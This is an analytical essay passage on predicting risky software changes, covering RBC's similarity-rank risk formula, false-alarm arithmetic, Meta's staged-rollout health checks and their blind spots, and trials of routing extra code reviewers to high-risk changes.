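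The Royal Bank of Canada's model shows how easily a system can lose the second number. For each new change, it finds the 100 most similar past changes and adds up a contribution from those that caused incidents. The contribution depends on the severity of the incident and on how high the past change ranks in two lists, one based on meaning and one on matching words:

contribution = (0.4 / (60 + rank by meaning) + 0.6 / (60 + rank by words)) × severity points

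The formula uses the ranks of past changes and discards their similarities to the new one. In the list based on meaning, the closest past change has rank 1 whether it is nearly identical to the new change or merely the least different in the record. If none of the 100 caused an incident, the total is zero both for the first edit to a distributed cache and for an edit with 100 near-identical harmless predecessors. Arulpragasam and colleagues could get a basic unfamiliarity score with almost no extra work by also storing how similar the closest match was.

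A sceptic could object that most flagged changes are still safe. In the invented figures for Meta's lower half, familiar changes have a risk of 0.028 per cent and unfamiliar ones 2 per cent. If only one in 157 flagged changes is actually unfamiliar, the average risk of a flagged change is about 0.04 per cent, well below the company-wide average of 0.17 per cent.

The objection is right about the average, so a flag doesn't justify treating a change as dangerous. But the 2 per cent is a guess, and the risk score can't correct it. The flagged group mixes many ordinary changes with a few whose risk may be far higher. A little work can often separate them, so it makes sense to withhold automatic approval until that work is done.

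### What the false alarms cost

The figure of one flag in 157 comes from a simple calculation. Adams and colleagues report that Meta's automatic review system handles up to 25,000 changes a day. Assume that 10 of these are truly unfamiliar and that a detector catches 8 of them, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent:

| | Changes | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfamiliar | 10 | 8 |
| Familiar | 24,990 | about 1,250 |
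| Total | 25,000 | about 1,258 |

Only 0.6 per cent of the flags are correct. Even a detector that caught every unfamiliar change would do little better at this false-alarm rate, with 10 correct flags among 1,260. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.03 per cent, or one false alarm per 3,100 familiar changes. None of the detectors tested on tables or code comes close to that rate while still catching most unfamiliar inputs.

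Having a person review every flag would take a great deal of staff time. At the Royal Bank of Canada, an approver takes about 10 minutes to review a change. At that rate, 1,258 flags would take 210 hours a day, the full working time of 26 people. If 2 per cent of unfamiliar changes cause incidents, the 8 that the detector catches each day would include one that causes an incident about every six days. The company would therefore need about 1,300 hours of review for each incident it might prevent, even if reviewers spotted every fault. Reviewers would probably stop taking the flags seriously long before they had worked that many hours.

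The first response to a flag should therefore cost seconds of machine time. Several options are available:

- Run a larger set of tests, including any that exercise code the change switches on for the first time.
- Compare the change with formal definitions, as CrowdStrike's build tools now do.
- Have an AI agent search the whole codebase for programs that depend on what the change alters.
- Put the new behaviour behind a switch, so that engineers can turn it off without another release.
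- Start the rollout on fewer machines and wait longer before widening it.

At Meta, an author whose change has a high risk score can already clear the warning with a plan for undoing the change safely, such as a switch of this kind, instead of getting extra review.

If the automatic checks cleared 95 per cent of the false alarms and wrongly cleared one of the 8 unfamiliar changes, about 70 flags a day would remain. About one in ten would mark an unfamiliar change, and reviewing them all would take less than 12 hours. These rates are invented, and a company would have to measure its own by planting known unfamiliar changes, taken from the earlier test's held-out groups, among ordinary ones.

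A company can also save effort by running the detector only on changes that would otherwise skip human review, since people will review the others anyway.

### Releasing slowly and measuring the effect

Staged rollout measures a change's actual effects, whereas scores and detectors rely on the change's resemblance to earlier ones. A staged rollout can therefore reveal a failure that nobody has seen before if that failure raises the error rate.

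KL and colleagues describe Meta's Service Health Checker, which every code and configuration change has to pass through. A change typically goes first to a test tier that imitates live traffic, then to a few live machines or a small region, and then in steps to the rest. At the end of each stage, the deployment system sends the checker a list of the machines that have the change. The checker gathers their measurements over a set period and applies rules that the service's owners have written. If a rule fails, most deployment systems restore the previous version, but some pause the rollout and alert an engineer.

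Each rule has three parts: a measurement, a limit and the stages at which it applies. The simplest limits are fixed, such as an error rate below 1 per cent. It is often better to compare machines that have the change with similar machines that don't. If traffic doubles at noon, it doubles for both groups, so the comparison allows for it.

A small first stage limits the damage from a faulty change but is poor at revealing rare faults. If CrowdStrike had sent its July 2024 rule to 1 per cent of the affected computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, and crashes on that scale would have been easy to detect. But if a fault affects one request in 100,000 and the first machines handle 10,000 requests, the fault has only about a 10 per cent chance of occurring even once. Meta therefore lets owners skip some rules at the smallest stages, where the measurements are too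 noisy to be useful.

False alarms were the main problem once thousands of services were using the system. Owners stopped investigating rules that kept raising them, and each one also delayed a release. Meta responded by estimating the precision and recall of every rule and letting owners replay a proposed rule against the last 30 days of data. Over a year, the false-positive rate fell from 12.1 to 2.7 per cent. Two senior engineers checked 500 randomly chosen failures and found that the reported rate was too low by only 0.5 per cent.

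That is strong evidence that the alarms became more trustworthy, but it doesn't show how many harmful changes the system lets through. KL and colleagues say that each year the system prevents a significant number of incidents that all earlier tests had missed, but they don't give that number or the share of all harmful rollouts it catches.

#### Failures that health checks miss

A rollout can finish before a slow fault becomes visible. KL and colleagues mention faults that emerge only after hours of accumulated traffic, and no deployment system can wait indefinitely, because other changes are queued. Microsoft's faulty release ran for more than three months before it failed, far longer than any practical waiting period.

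Dormant code can pass a staged rollout for a similar reason. Google's faulty quota code never ran during its region-by-region rollout, so the rollout could not expose the fault. The policy entry that later triggered the code was not released in stages.

Comparing changed machines with unchanged ones can also miss a fault that affects both groups. If a change on 1 per cent of machines overloads a database that all of them share, errors rise in both groups and the difference between them stays near zero. A fixed limit on errors could still catch the fault if the owners had set one. Once every machine has the change, there are no unchanged machines left to compare with.

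A change sometimes damages a service that belongs to another team. To catch this, Meta looks for services whose measurements have moved together in the past. When one of them rolls out a change, Meta also runs the rules of the important services related to it. This finds some failures that a service's own rules would miss. However, it depends on history again, and a new session cache has no past measurements to compare with those of other services.

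New services also start with the weakest checks. Meta gives each one a default set of rules for general signs of trouble, such as crashes, memory use and errors, and most owners never change them. These rules might miss a cache that quickly returns the wrong user's session.

Meta is testing a learned model on about 5 per cent of services to estimate how likely each deployment is to fail. In early results, the model recommended limits that were 30 per cent looser without reducing the share of failures caught. Service owners don't yet receive these recommendations. If Meta relaxed limits for deployments that resemble safe ones, an unfamiliar change that looks ordinary could get the looser limits too, and staged rollout would be less independent of the risk score.

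### Directing reviewers' attention

Some flagged changes will still need human review. In a Meta trial that gave half of the highest-scoring changes an extra reviewer, Paraspatki and colleagues found 9 per cent more long comments and 5.6 per cent more people commenting. Authors also submitted 4.9 per cent more versions of their changes. Reviewers spent only 1 per cent more time on each change, and the time from publication to landing rose by 0.45 per cent. The number of outright rejections did not differ measurably.

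Engineers complained that the extra reviewer often lacked relevant knowledge, so the team built a new system for choosing one. A second trial compared the two systems on 5,372 changes from the riskiest 2.5 per cent. Reviewers chosen by the new system made 9.9 per cent more comments and accepted 7.8 per cent more changes, but the total number of comments, the share of changes withdrawn and the final risk scores did not clearly differ between the two systems. Better matching may mostly have changed who did the reviewing, although the two-week trial could have missed small improvements.

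Both trials show that a company can move reviewers' attention towards selected changes without slowing releases much. Neither trial counted incidents, so it is still unknown whether that attention prevents outages. Both also selected changes by high risk score, so neither would have included an unfamiliar change with a low score.

The new system would also have difficulty finding a suitable reviewer for an unfamiliar change. Its training target gives 55 per cent of the weight to how much a candidate has worked with the author or followed the author's changes, and 25 per cent to experience with the files. Nobody has experience with the first files of the login team's cache, so the ranking would depend mainly on candidates' history with the author. An engineer who has run a distributed cache elsewhere in the company might be a much better choice but could rank low.
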